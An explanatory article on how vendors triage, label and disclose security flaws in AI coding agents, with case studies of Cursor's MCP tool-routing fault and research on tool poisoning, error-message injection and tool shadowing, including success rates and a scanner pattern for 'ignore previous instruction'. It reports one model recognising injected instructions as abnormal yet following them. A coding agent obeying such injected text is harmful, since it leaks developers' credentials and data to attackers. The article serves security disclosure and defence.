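# How software vendors classify and disclose security flaws in AI coding agents

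## What happens when someone reports a flaw in a coding agent?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools for a developer. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor. Because a coding agent acts on a machine that holds files and passwords, security researchers look for ways to make it do harm and report what they find to the agent's vendor. The vendor then decides whether the report describes a security vulnerability, an ordinary bug, intended behavior or a risk the user accepted. That decision affects how soon anyone fixes the problem, whether the researcher is paid for the report and whether users hear about it.

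The procedure for handling reports of flaws in coding agents is older than the agents. It developed for software whose behaviour follows from its code, whereas a coding agent's actions depend largely on text, some of which comes from strangers.

### How a coding agent carries out a task

Take the request "fix the failing tests", an example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The developer types it into the host, the application that runs the model, keeps the list of tools and carries out the calls the model asks for. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. The host does not send the developer's sentence to the model on its own. As Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, describe it, each request has these parts:

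- the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the maker of the host;
- the list of available tools, with a description of each;
- the context, which includes the developer's request and the conversation so far.

The model's reply names one tool and its parameters, which here would be the tool that runs shell commands and the command that starts the test suite. The model cannot run anything itself, so the host runs the command on the developer's machine. The host then adds the output, including any error messages, to the context and sends it all back to the model. The next replies may call for a file search, then the contents of a file, and later an edit. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call. One task can chain dozens of calls.

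Some tools come with the host, and others are added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic announced it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* as a replacement for the separate connections developers had to build for every data source. For instance, a developer who wants the agent to query a database adds an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The server can run on the developer's machine or on someone else's.

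The host first requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and expected parameters. The example in the specification is a weather tool that takes a location. When the model's reply names that tool and gives "New York", the host passes the call to the server, which returns the temperature and conditions as text. The host then passes that text to the model like any other result. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host keeps the full conversation and is responsible for obtaining the user's consent and keeping servers separate from one another.

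### Where outside text enters, and what it can reach

The developer's own words are often a small part of what the model receives. The context also includes file contents, command output and results from MCP servers. Claude Code loads a project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. Someone who writes a library that the developer downloads, or who operates an MCP server, can therefore get text into the context. The model receives all of it as text, and nothing reliably marks which parts are the developer's instructions and which are material the developer only wanted it to read.

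Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a comment in a source file might contain an instruction to copy a private file to some address. A human reviewer would find the comment odd and move on, but a model may respond with a tool call to copy the file, and the host may carry out the call.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for attack because they reach the model before it calls any tool. Li and Gao studied an attacker who controls only the descriptions on their own MCP server. These descriptions could steer the model towards a tool and parameters chosen by the attacker, including ones that read credential files, without any malicious code on the server. The hosts did not independently check what the model returned, and even tried to run a tool that no longer existed but was still mentioned in the conversation history. The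 experiments covered four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop), with five runs for each pairing of host and model, which is enough to show that the attacks can work but not to give a general success rate. Suspicious descriptions seem to be rare in public listings. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries and screened those from the four registries that only index servers. They found 18 servers with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions and 833 with exploitable flaws in their code.

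The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do, which is usually a great deal. A coding agent on a developer's machine normally runs under the developer's account, so the operating system gives it the same rights as the developer. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command the user could, including build tools, package managers and system utilities. Agents have this access because they would be of little use to developers if they couldn't install packages or run builds.

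Vendors put controls between the model's reply and the machine. The most common is a prompt asking the user to approve a tool call. The hosts that Li and Gao surveyed showed this prompt by default, but users could switch to an "auto-run" mode that skipped it for some or all tools. Under the current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a person "should" always be able to refuse a call, so the safeguard is recommended but not required.

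Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code have started in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Users can still choose manual mode, in which they approve file edits and most shell commands themselves. Anthropic also offers a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses shell commands can reach, but warns that no system is completely immune to attack. The central question in many reports about coding agents is whether one of these controls failed or the user had switched it off.

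### From a private report to a public advisory

Most vendors ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the vendor has had time to fix it. The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, says coordinated disclosure is meant to reduce the attacker's advantage while the vendor fixes the flaw. CERT/CC divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

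Someone who finds a flaw must first work out where to report it. For Claude Code, Anthropic asks finders to keep the flaw private, submit it through the platform HackerOne with detailed steps for reproducing it, and allow time for a fix. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay people who report security flaws in their products. Many AI companies have more than one reporting channel, and researchers often do not know which to use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they differed widely in which reports they accept and what information they ask for. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, has four required fields, while CERT/CC's has 13.

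Flaw reports are harder to handle for coding agents because one company may supply the model, another the host and a third the MCP server. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, since people can use Claude on a website or inside a product such as Cursor. Most forms collect only the model's name.

The report then goes through triage, the first sorting of reports. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The agencies suggest that a vendor respond to the finder within a set time, such as two to three business days, and keep these reports away from ordinary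 customer support, where staff may overlook them. If a vendor pays for HackerOne's triage service, HackerOne's staff look at the report first and the vendor's own team reviews their work.

Whoever triages the report tries to reproduce the flaw, which is harder when a language model is involved because the same input can produce different replies. An attack that worked for the finder may fail on the vendor's first attempt. Li and Gao repeated each of their experiments for this reason. A good report on a coding agent therefore needs the model version, the permission settings and the number of successful attempts, as well as the steps, to help the vendor reproduce the result.

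The vendor then classifies the report. For example, GitLab, which makes a software development platform, describes its routine in *HackerOne Process*. A GitLab engineer reviews HackerOne's validation and checks whether the report is out of scope, a feature, merely informative or a duplicate. If it is none of these, the engineer calculates a severity score from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), opens an internal ticket with a due date, alerts the relevant team and marks the report as "Triaged".

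CISA advises vendors assessing risk not to assume that customers have put the recommended protections in place. A vendor that rates a flaw in a coding agent as minor because careful users run the agent in a sandbox would go against this advice.

The vendor's developers then prepare a fix or another remedy, such as a change to the default settings. CISA recommends that they let the finder test it and that they search the product for other flaws of the same type. On HackerOne, the report moves to "Retesting" while the finder checks the repair, and to "Resolved" once the vendor confirms it.

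After that the vendor tells the public, normally through an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Several abbreviations appear in almost every advisory:

- A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability. Scanners, advisories and security teams all use it to refer to the same flaw. The letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.
- A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, so the company that made the flawed software often has the first say on whether the flaw receives an identifier.
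- CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public catalogue of types of software weakness. CWE-61, for instance, covers programs that follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, to places they should not reach. An advisory cites a CWE entry to explain the root cause.

Some vendors make silent fixes, which remove a flaw without an advisory or CVE. CISA advises against the practice, and the guide cites CERT/CC's reasoning that users are far less likely to install an update when they haven't been told what it fixes. Users carry out the last phase, deployment, and the flaw remains on their machines until they install the new version.

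### What the labels mean

Not every report leads to an advisory. The table lists the labels a report can receive and what usually follows from each. Programmes differ, particularly on payment.

| Label | The vendor's finding | Repair | Bounty | Public notice | Detection by scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The product has a security flaw | Ahead of new features and routine bugs, depending on severity | Likely, if the programme pays and the report is in scope | An advisory, often with a CVE | Yes, through the CVE |
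| Functional issue | The product has a fault, but not a security flaw | In the ordinary bug queue | Usually none | At most a line in the release notes | No |
| Intended behaviour | The product did what its designers meant it to do | None, though the vendor may clarify the documentation | None | None | No |
| Out of scope | The programme's rules exclude this product or type of report | Only if another team takes it up | Usually none | Usually none | Only if a CVE comes by another route |
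| Informative | The information is valid but needs no action | None planned | Usually none | Usually none | No |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the vendor already knew of it | The same as for the original report | Usually only for the first finder | The same as for the original report | The same as for the original report |

These labels are confusing partly because they come from different places. "Functional issue" and "intended behaviour" are conclusions about the product, while "Informative" is a status on a platform. HackerOne's *Report States* has no separate status for either conclusion, so a vendor that reaches one must pick from the existing statuses. According to HackerOne, vendors often use Informative for submissions that are out of scope, issues they have already listed as known, and risks they know about and have chosen to accept. Reports that wait more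 than 30 days for further details from the finder also close as Informative automatically. The status alone therefore does not show whether the vendor disputes the flaw, accepts it or never finished reviewing it.

A report's status also affects the finder's reputation on the platform. A Resolved report adds seven points, while an Informative one, the mildest form of rejection, leaves the score unchanged. "Not Applicable", for reports with no valid, reproducible issue and no demonstrated security implications, subtracts five points, and "Spam" subtracts ten. Triaged is a positive early sign, but in rare cases a vendor can change the status to Informative or Duplicate after a closer look.

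A report's status also affects whether it becomes public. By default, HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* makes the contents of a Resolved report public within 30 days of either side asking for disclosure, unless the other side objects. This default does not cover reports closed as Informative, Duplicate or Not Applicable. A rejected report is therefore likely to stay private unless the finder takes further steps, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the vendor was right.

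Scanners, which compare the software on each machine with lists of known vulnerabilities, matter most to organisations with many machines. CVE identifiers let scanners do this automatically, and the CVE Program's *Terminology* lists this as one of the identifiers' purposes. If a vendor fixes a flaw in a coding agent as a functional issue, the scanner has no CVE record to match. A company with a thousand developers would then have to read the release notes to learn that some of them are running a vulnerable version, and the notes may not mention the flaw. CISA adds that the US government's own vulnerability response depends on CVE records.

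### Payment, vulnerability and repair are separate decisions

A vendor's single reply to a report reflects three decisions, each made on different grounds.

A company may decline to pay a bounty for a real flaw because someone else reported it first or because the programme's rules exclude that type of attack. Google, for example, distinguishes four categories of prompt attack, and Longpre and colleagues found that its reward programme covers three of them. Google still wants reports of the fourth category, content violations, but treats them as out of scope for rewards and takes them through other channels.

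The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as involving a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, or conditions that allow a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy". A flaw can meet this definition whether or not the vendor pays for the report. The CVE Program also requires each CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that would restrict assigning or publishing it. A vendor that accepts requests only through a bounty programme with such terms gives up its right to decide first whether to assign an identifier.

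Vendors and finders can easily disagree about whether a flaw in a coding agent meets the definition, because the answer depends heavily on the product's security policy. A vendor can set out a threat model, which states the attackers and situations the product is meant to withstand, and judge reports against it. A finder can point to the word "implicit" in the definition and reply that users reasonably expect more protection than the vendor has promised.

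Whether the product should change depends on engineering and priorities. CERT/CC treats a report's validity and its priority separately, since developers rarely have time to deal with every valid report when it arrives. A vendor may accept that a vulnerability exists and leave it unfixed for months, or improve a product that it believes had no vulnerability. Li and Gao make the same distinction. They use "security vulnerabilities" only for concrete, exploitable flaws, mainly in the code of MCP servers, and describe the missing checks in hosts as design limitations. They still reported their findings to the hosts' makers.

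Suppose a researcher shows that a tool description on a malicious MCP server can lead an agent to open a file of passwords when the user has turned on auto-run. The bounty team may refuse to pay because its rules exclude attacks through servers that users install themselves. Whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on what the vendor promised. If the vendor stated in its documentation that files outside the project folder need approval even in auto-run, the host failed to enforce the vendor's policy and the case for a vulnerability is strong. If the vendor warned there that auto-run removes every prompt, it can reasonably argue that the behaviour is intended. In either case, the product team may decide to add a warning in the next release.

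The hardest outcome for users is when the vendor changes the product but does not classify the reported flaw as a vulnerability. The new version is safer, but no advisory explains why anyone should install it. The finder is likely to call this a silent fix, while the vendor will regard it as an improvement to a product that had no flaw. A finder who disagrees with the vendor can request a CVE from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that acts as a CNA of last resort. MITRE accepts such requests when the vendor is unwilling to make one, provided that the claim is new and valid under the CVE Program's rules.

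## When is a wrong tool call a functional bug, and when is it a security flaw?

Tool confusion is a fault in which the host runs a tool on the wrong MCP server because two servers offer tools with the same name. Li and Gao found it in Cursor and reported it. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified the report as a functional issue, so the open question is whether that classification was right.

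### How Cursor ran the wrong tool

Cursor starts a separate client process for each MCP server but merges the tools from all the servers into one list for the model. To tell them apart, it puts the server's name in front of the tool's name. Li and Gao set up two servers, "email-mcp-server" and "mcp-tools", which both offered a tool called send_email. Each tool returned a different message, so the result would reveal which one had run. They then compared OpenAI's log of the model's replies with what Cursor did:

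1. The user asked the agent to send an email saying "hola" to a certain address.
2. Cursor sent the model this request and the list of tools, in which the send_email tool from email-mcp-server came first.
3. The model replied with a call to the send_email tool from mcp-tools, with the address and the text as parameters.
4. Cursor ran the send_email tool from email-mcp-server.
5. The message from email-mcp-server went back to the model as the result of the call.

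Cursor always ran the tool listed first, whichever one the model had chosen. The list follows the order of the servers in the user's configuration file. Cursor showed the model the server's name with each tool but ignored that name when it made the call. The model had made no mistake, and both servers had behaved normally.

An attacker whose server came first in the file would receive the address and text of an email meant for another server. The published log shows that Cursor misroutes calls, but it does not quite show this theft, because the call went from the researchers' experimental server to the one they had labelled the victim. The theft would occur if the servers were in the opposite order.

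Li and Gao sent their server code, configurations and screenshots to the address in Cursor's security policy. They do not say why Cursor chose the label.

### Whether Cursor has fixed the fault

The same fault occurred in Cursor with no attacker involved. In *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly*, a thread on Cursor's public forum, a user of version 0.49.6 reported connecting MCP servers for GitHub and the project tracker Linear, which both offer a tool called list_issues. Calls meant for Linear went to GitHub and failed because GitHub's tool needs an extra parameter. When the user reversed the order of the servers, calls meant for GitHub went to Linear.

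In *CRITICAL BUG*, which concerns a November 2025 build, a user was running commands with full administrator rights on several machines, so a command meant for one machine could do devastating damage on another. Cursor's staff called this a "critical issue" and escalated it. That is consistent with the functional label, because a bug can be severe without being a security flaw.

Cursor then fixed the fault in stages. In *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name When Multiple Servers Expose Same Tool*, staff told a user with two database accounts that it was a known issue, and users later confirmed that version 2.3 routed their calls correctly. But in *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system with MCP*, a software company ran a separate MCP server for each customer, and in version 2.3.34 the agent read data and took actions in only one customer's account. Staff replied that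 users had confirmed the fix only for servers on their own machines, and these were remote. In *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*, another user still saw the fault in version 2.3.41, from January 2026. Staff said version 2.4 should fix it.

Cursor also changed how the agent finds MCP tools. According to Katz in *Dynamic context discovery*, Cursor now keeps tool descriptions in one folder per server instead of a flat index. Katz presents this as a way to save context, reporting 46.9% fewer tokens in runs that called an MCP tool, and does not mention misrouted calls.

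The symptom had changed by version 2.6.21, from March 2026. In *Multiple HTTP MCP servers in one project*, a user with two remote database servers found that the agent could reach only one. Calls to the other failed with an error that the server did not exist, even after the user gave the tools different names. Staff connected this to the earlier fault, which they described as partly fixed. The change improves security because a failed call sends no data to the wrong server.

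Cursor's staff gave all this news in forum replies, none of which mentions an advisory or a CVE.

### A similar fault that received a CVE

WeKnora, Tencent's open-source framework for searching and interpreting documents, had a similar fault. According to MITRE's *WeKnora* (2026), a malicious remote MCP server could register a tool that overwrote a legitimate one, because WeKnora constructed tool names ambiguously. The attacker could then redirect the model's calls and obtain the system prompt and context. GitHub, the CNA, assigned CVE-2026-30856 and filed the flaw under CWE-706, which covers names that a program resolves incorrectly. Tencent fixed it in version 0.3.0.

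When two tools had the same name, WeKnora let one replace the other, while Cursor kept both and ran the first. In both products, a call meant for one server could go to another. GitLab's advisory for the WeKnora flaw, *CVE-2026-30856* (2026), lists a Cursor forum thread among its references. A user of Cursor 0.48.2 had reported the collision as an ordinary bug in that thread, *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*.

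GitHub and the US National Vulnerability Database also disagreed about how serious the WeKnora flaw was. According to SUSE, a Linux vendor, GitHub gave it a CVSS score of 5.9 and the database gave it 7.6. GitHub rated it as a complex attack that requires some privileges, while the database rated it as a simple attack that requires none.

### Calls to missing tools and malicious descriptions

Li and Gao tested their four hosts with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Claude Desktop, which supports only the Claude model. They ran each experiment five times on each of the ten host-model pairs, for a total of 50 runs per experiment. Only Cursor confused tools with the same name, but all four hosts had two other problems.

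The first was a call to a tool that no longer exists. When a user removes a server, its tools disappear from the current list but may remain in the conversation history. If the model finds nothing suitable in the list, it may pick an old tool from the history. No host checked whether the tool still existed before calling it, so the call failed. After receiving the error message, the model sometimes chose an unsuitable tool instead. Windsurf handled this best and Cline worst.

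The other problem was the attack through tool descriptions, which Li and Gao call tool poisoning. They also tried a variant in which the tool fails on purpose and returns an error message containing the attacker's instructions. They tested three goals for the attacker. Adding up their results for all ten pairs gives these totals:

| Attacker's goal | Successes through descriptions | Successes through error messages |
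|---|---|---|
| Misuse the host's built-in tools, such as the one that reads files | 42 of 50 runs | 48 of 50 runs |
| Extract the system prompt, tool list or conversation history | 41 of 50 runs | 47 of 50 runs |
| Misuse tools on other servers that act with the user's credentials | 30 of 50 runs | 37 of 50 runs |

The results depended heavily on the model. Malicious descriptions worked in 44 of 45 runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51 of 60 with Claude Sonnet 4, but only 18 of 45 with GPT-4o. Gemini sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal and followed them anyway. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the attack would work today.

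A malicious tool description can also divert an email without tool confusion. In what Li and Gao call tool shadowing, one tool's description causes the model to put the attacker's address into a call to a different, legitimate tool. The host then sends the call to the correct server with the wrong recipient. The email is diverted in both cases, but tool confusion results from an error in the host's code, whereas shadowing results from the model choosing the wrong parameters.

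### The case for each label

One argument for calling tool confusion a functional issue is that it usually happens when two non-malicious servers share a tool name and the agent calls the wrong one. Such collisions are common. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 MCP servers and found name collisions between 775 tools. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers. Another argument is that a developer would fix the fault the same way whether or not an attacker could use it, by making the host take the server's name into account.

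A vendor could add that the attack works only if the user installs the attacker's server, that server offers a tool with the right name, and the configuration file lists it before the legitimate server. An attacker who has persuaded a user to install a malicious server can also try tool poisoning, which offers more to gain than one misrouted call.

There is also a case for calling this a security flaw, because an attacker who controls one server can receive data meant for another. Under the MCP architecture, the host must keep servers apart, and Cursor, as the host, failed to do so. Other software handled the same situation safely. Microsoft notes that Claude Code adds unique prefixes to tool names and that OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, raises an error. Users also have little chance of noticing the wrong call. In *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*, the user complained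 that the chat named one server while the call ran on another, so anyone who approved the call would have relied on false information.

The comparison with tool poisoning is also weaker than it looks, because poisoning depends on the model following suspicious text, which a scanner may detect. Li and Gao's scanner, MCPInspect, searches descriptions for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction". A server that exploits tool confusion needs only an ordinary tool name like send_email, and in Cursor the misrouting happened every time.

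Li and Gao class hosts' missing checks as design limitations, yet they also call Cursor "vulnerable to tool confusion", so their terms do not settle whether the fault is a functional bug or a security flaw. "Design limitation" describes it poorly, because Cursor's code made a specific error: it discarded the correct server's name, which was in the model's reply.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any wrong tool call:

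- **Is there an attacker?** It is enough that someone could exploit the fault on purpose, even if the person who reported it met it by accident.
- **What does the attacker control?** An attack that needs only a tool's name is easier than one that needs access to the user's configuration file.
- **Which boundary does the call cross?** The trust boundary may lie between two servers, between a server and the developer's files, or between two users.
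- **What does the attacker gain?** The gain should be something the attacker could not already get by other means.

The table applies them to Li and Gao's three findings.

| Test | Tool confusion | Calls to missing tools | Malicious descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Possible, though the fault also occurs without one | None in the cases studied | Always |
| Control | One server and its tool names, but not its place in the list | Nothing relevant | The text that one server supplies |
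| Boundary | Between two servers | None, since the call fails | Between a server and the developer's files, conversation or other tools |
| Gain | Data from calls meant for another server, and a chance to return false results | None | Credential files, private conversations and actions in the user's name |
| Likely label | Security flaw | Functional bug | Security risk, but vendors may deny that the product has a flaw |

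By these tests, "functional issue" correctly describes the cause of tool confusion but leaves out what an attacker could do with it. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability does not exclude exploitable weaknesses that also cause accidents. An attack is less likely because the user must first choose to install the malicious server, but that is more a reason to lower the severity score, as GitHub did for WeKnora, than to reject the security label.

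A call to a missing tool is a functional bug as long as the call fails. It would be a security flaw if a user had removed a server because they no longer trusted it and the host could still reach that server. The host would then be sending data to a party whose access the user had withdrawn.

Malicious tool descriptions do the most damage but are the hardest to trace to a fault in the product. The host is working as designed when it passes the description to the model and makes the resulting call. A vendor can therefore accept that the attack works but deny that its code contains a flaw. The vendor's written scope rules may also exclude such attacks.

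Whether a wrong tool call crosses a security boundary often depends on facts that a bug report leaves out. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) describes a case in which several Claude Code sessions on one server began "looking at a different repository", and classifies it as a fault in session handling. This is a functional bug if one developer owns all the sessions, but a security flaw if they belong to different customers, because the server has then shown one customer's code to another.

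### Missing protocol rules: security reports or compliance work?

In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) applied what looks like a stricter test to MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP clients and servers. The MCP specification they studied has 275 clauses, which are rules for messages between client and server. Only 59 are unconditional requirements. They used program analysis and a language model to check ten SDKs against all 275 clauses, and found 1,270 cases in which an SDK had not implemented a clause.

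They then asked whether each gap would let an attacker control a message's content (its payload) or when it is sent (its timing). They counted a gap as exploitable if the attacker could control either, and called it "a normal bug" otherwise. A language model applied this test and marked 1,265 of the 1,270 gaps as exploitable.

The exploitability test removed only five of the 1,270 gaps, less than 1%, so it does little to separate security flaws from ordinary bugs. Human reviewers checked 200 of the gaps and found that 28 were false alarms, including 7 of the 20 from the Python SDK. At that rate, well over a hundred of the 1,270 would be false alarms, and the test removed at most five of them. Yang and colleagues did not measure the test's accuracy directly and relied on maintainers' responses to their reports.

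They submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20: all three sent privately to the MCP project through HackerOne, one for the Go SDK, one for the TypeScript SDK and 15 of the 20 for the Python SDK. The Python maintainers labelled those 15 "ready for work" and gave five of them high priority. They marked the five unacknowledged Python reports as duplicates of a proposal for conformance testing, which checks whether SDKs follow the specification.

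The Python figures are weak evidence that the maintainers saw security flaws. Their issue tracker is public, so Yang and colleagues reported only that the SDK did not follow the specification and left out how an attacker could exploit each gap. The maintainers accepted the reports as compliance work because the researchers had presented them that way.

Three of the reports fare very differently under the four tests:

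- **Access tokens.** The specification forbids clients to send an MCP server a token that another server's authorisation system issued. The Python SDK checked only that a token existed and had not expired, so a malicious server could receive a token meant for another. This crosses the same boundary as tool confusion and gives the attacker more. Maintainers gave it the highest priority, but also tagged it as a good first task for new contributors.
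- **Changes to tools.** Servers should notify the client when their list of tools changes, and the Python SDK did not do so automatically. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could use this to change its descriptions unnoticed. But the server is the party that sends the notification, so a dishonest operator could stay silent with any SDK. The attacker gains little from the gap. The MCP security team confirmed the report, but described the behaviour as something servers should do "as a best practice".
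- **Pings.** The specification recommends that users be able to configure how often one side checks that the other is still responding. The Python SDK offered no such setting, so one side could flood the other with requests. The attacker could slow or stop a service but would not obtain any data. Maintainers gave this a low priority and labelled it an improvement to compliance.

Moving some reports into conformance testing can save time. Yang and colleagues estimated that each report took them about 30 minutes to write, or more than 500 hours for all the gaps, while a shared test can find the same gap in every SDK. But users can't tell from a failed conformance test whether the gap exposes them to attack. The token report needed a security assessment as well as a place in the test suite.

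### How many bugs in coding agents are security bugs?

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI into five types. The bugs come from reports on the tools' public GitHub pages that developers had closed by 12 December 2025. The researchers removed duplicates and cases of user error by hand.

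| Type | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 1,567 | 795 | 225 | 2,587 | 67.0% |
| Usability and interface | 422 | 220 | 48 | 690 | 17.9% |
| Compatibility | 147 | 117 | 30 | 294 | 7.6% |
| Performance | 170 | 38 | 19 | 227 | 5.9% |
| Security | 37 | 22 | 7 | 66 | 1.7% |

Zhang and colleagues define a functional bug as one that stops a core capability from working as intended, including a tool call that produces the wrong output. Their security category covers unsafe behaviour that may allow unauthorised access, expose data or cause unintended destruction, whether or not an attacker is involved. One of their examples is an agent that performs a destructive operation on a code repository without asking for proper permission, which could happen by accident.

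Tool confusion fits both definitions, but each bug in the study has only one type. A report like the one about GitHub and Linear, in which the user sees only a failed call, would most naturally count as functional. The totals also depend on whether bugs are sorted by type or by root cause. Zhang and colleagues listed "permissions and security" as the root cause of 160 of the same bugs, more than twice the number in the security type. Over half of those 160 were operations that failed because the tool had too few privileges, which inconveniences the user but doesn't help an attacker.

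The 1.7% figure almost certainly understates the share of security flaws among all faults found in these tools. Anthropic asks people to report security flaws in Claude Code privately, so those who follow the instructions don't create public GitHub issues. The 66 security bugs are mainly ones that users described publicly, whether or not they recognised them as security problems.

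## What do vendors' written policies count as a vulnerability?

When a private report arrives, the vendor's staff compare it with the company's written disclosure policy. The policy covers where to send reports, which products and types of flaw the company will consider, and often the rewards. Vendors wrote most of these rules for ordinary software, and most vendors have added nothing about AI.

### What 264 AI companies publish

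In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. They took the names from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories and counted each company once. They then looked for a policy from each company on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, in the security contact files that many websites provide, through web searches, and on the company's own site.

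The study found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the 264 companies it sampled (36%). The other 168 had at least a contact address, and 40% of all 264 ran a bounty programme. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The researchers sorted the text of each policy under headings such as scope, rewards and legal terms. They took 422 passages from the 48 policies that mentioned AI and assigned them to themes. Two researchers coded 100 of these passages independently and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them coded the rest. The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies to see when the rules changed.

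Piao and colleagues then divided the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** These companies tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, publish detailed guidance. Another 29, including Amazon and GitLab, simply add AI products or flaws to an existing policy. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI reports to a separate channel that paid nothing.
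- **Silent (115 companies).** Their policies do not mention AI. Cursor is in this group.
- **Restrictive (103 companies).** Of these, 96 are the companies with no reporting channel, and only seven expressly refuse AI reports.

The name "restrictive" is therefore misleading, because most companies in the group have no policy. A vendor may also accept reports of attacks that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor's policy did not mention prompt injection, but the company had already patched a flaw that let an attacker run code that way. However, a researcher could not have known in advance that Cursor would accept the report.

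The figures count a company that sells both a model and a coding assistant as a model provider, so they do not show results for makers of coding agents separately. Model providers had the clearest rules, as 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel. Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in other ways. For example, 67% offered safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, compared with 18% of policies that did not mention AI.

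### Which AI flaws are in scope

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

| Type of flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
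| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it many queries. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

The paper's counts are a better guide than its percentages, some of which differ between the introduction and the body. For example, the in-scope share for hallucination is 17% in one place and 14% in another. The count is one mention out of seven, or 14%. The counts are also small. Prompt injection has 14 mentions, too few to show how most of the 264 companies would handle a report of it.

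Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws:

- **No demonstrable impact (eight vendors).** Asana, which makes project management software, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- **Expected behaviour (seven vendors).** The travel company Skyscanner described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".
- **Not reproducible (five vendors).** Meta excluded results that researchers could not reproduce consistently.
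- **Low risk (four vendors).** GitHub accepted some risks as a trade-off between security and usability.
- **No possible patch (two vendors).** OpenAI argued that model security issues do not suit bounty programmes because nobody can fix them directly.

A finder can answer some of these objections with better evidence, such as a demonstration that ends in stolen data or a record of repeated attempts. But if the vendor regards the behaviour as expected or impossible to patch, even a reliable and harmful attack may not count as a vulnerability. GitHub's reason also applies beyond AI. In GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, the same sentence introduces a long list that includes email settings and old browsers.

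Bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws generally paid at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of the 33 such programmes that Piao and colleagues found, 20 used the same price list for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The study's data end in August 2025. At least twenty of the companies changed their AI rules in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025. Some of the policies that matter most for coding agents have changed again since then.

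### The rules for coding agents in 2026

OpenAI has moved furthest from the position that Piao and colleagues recorded. In March 2026, it launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts some reports "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). These include third-party prompt injection if, at least 50% of the time, the attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a repost of a SecurityWeek article, lists OpenAI's coding agent Codex among the products covered and gives a top reward of $7,500.

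OpenAI may therefore pay for an attack that it does not call a vulnerability. GitHub's rules also determine who gets paid, whereas Microsoft's severity scale is a guide to classifying flaws.

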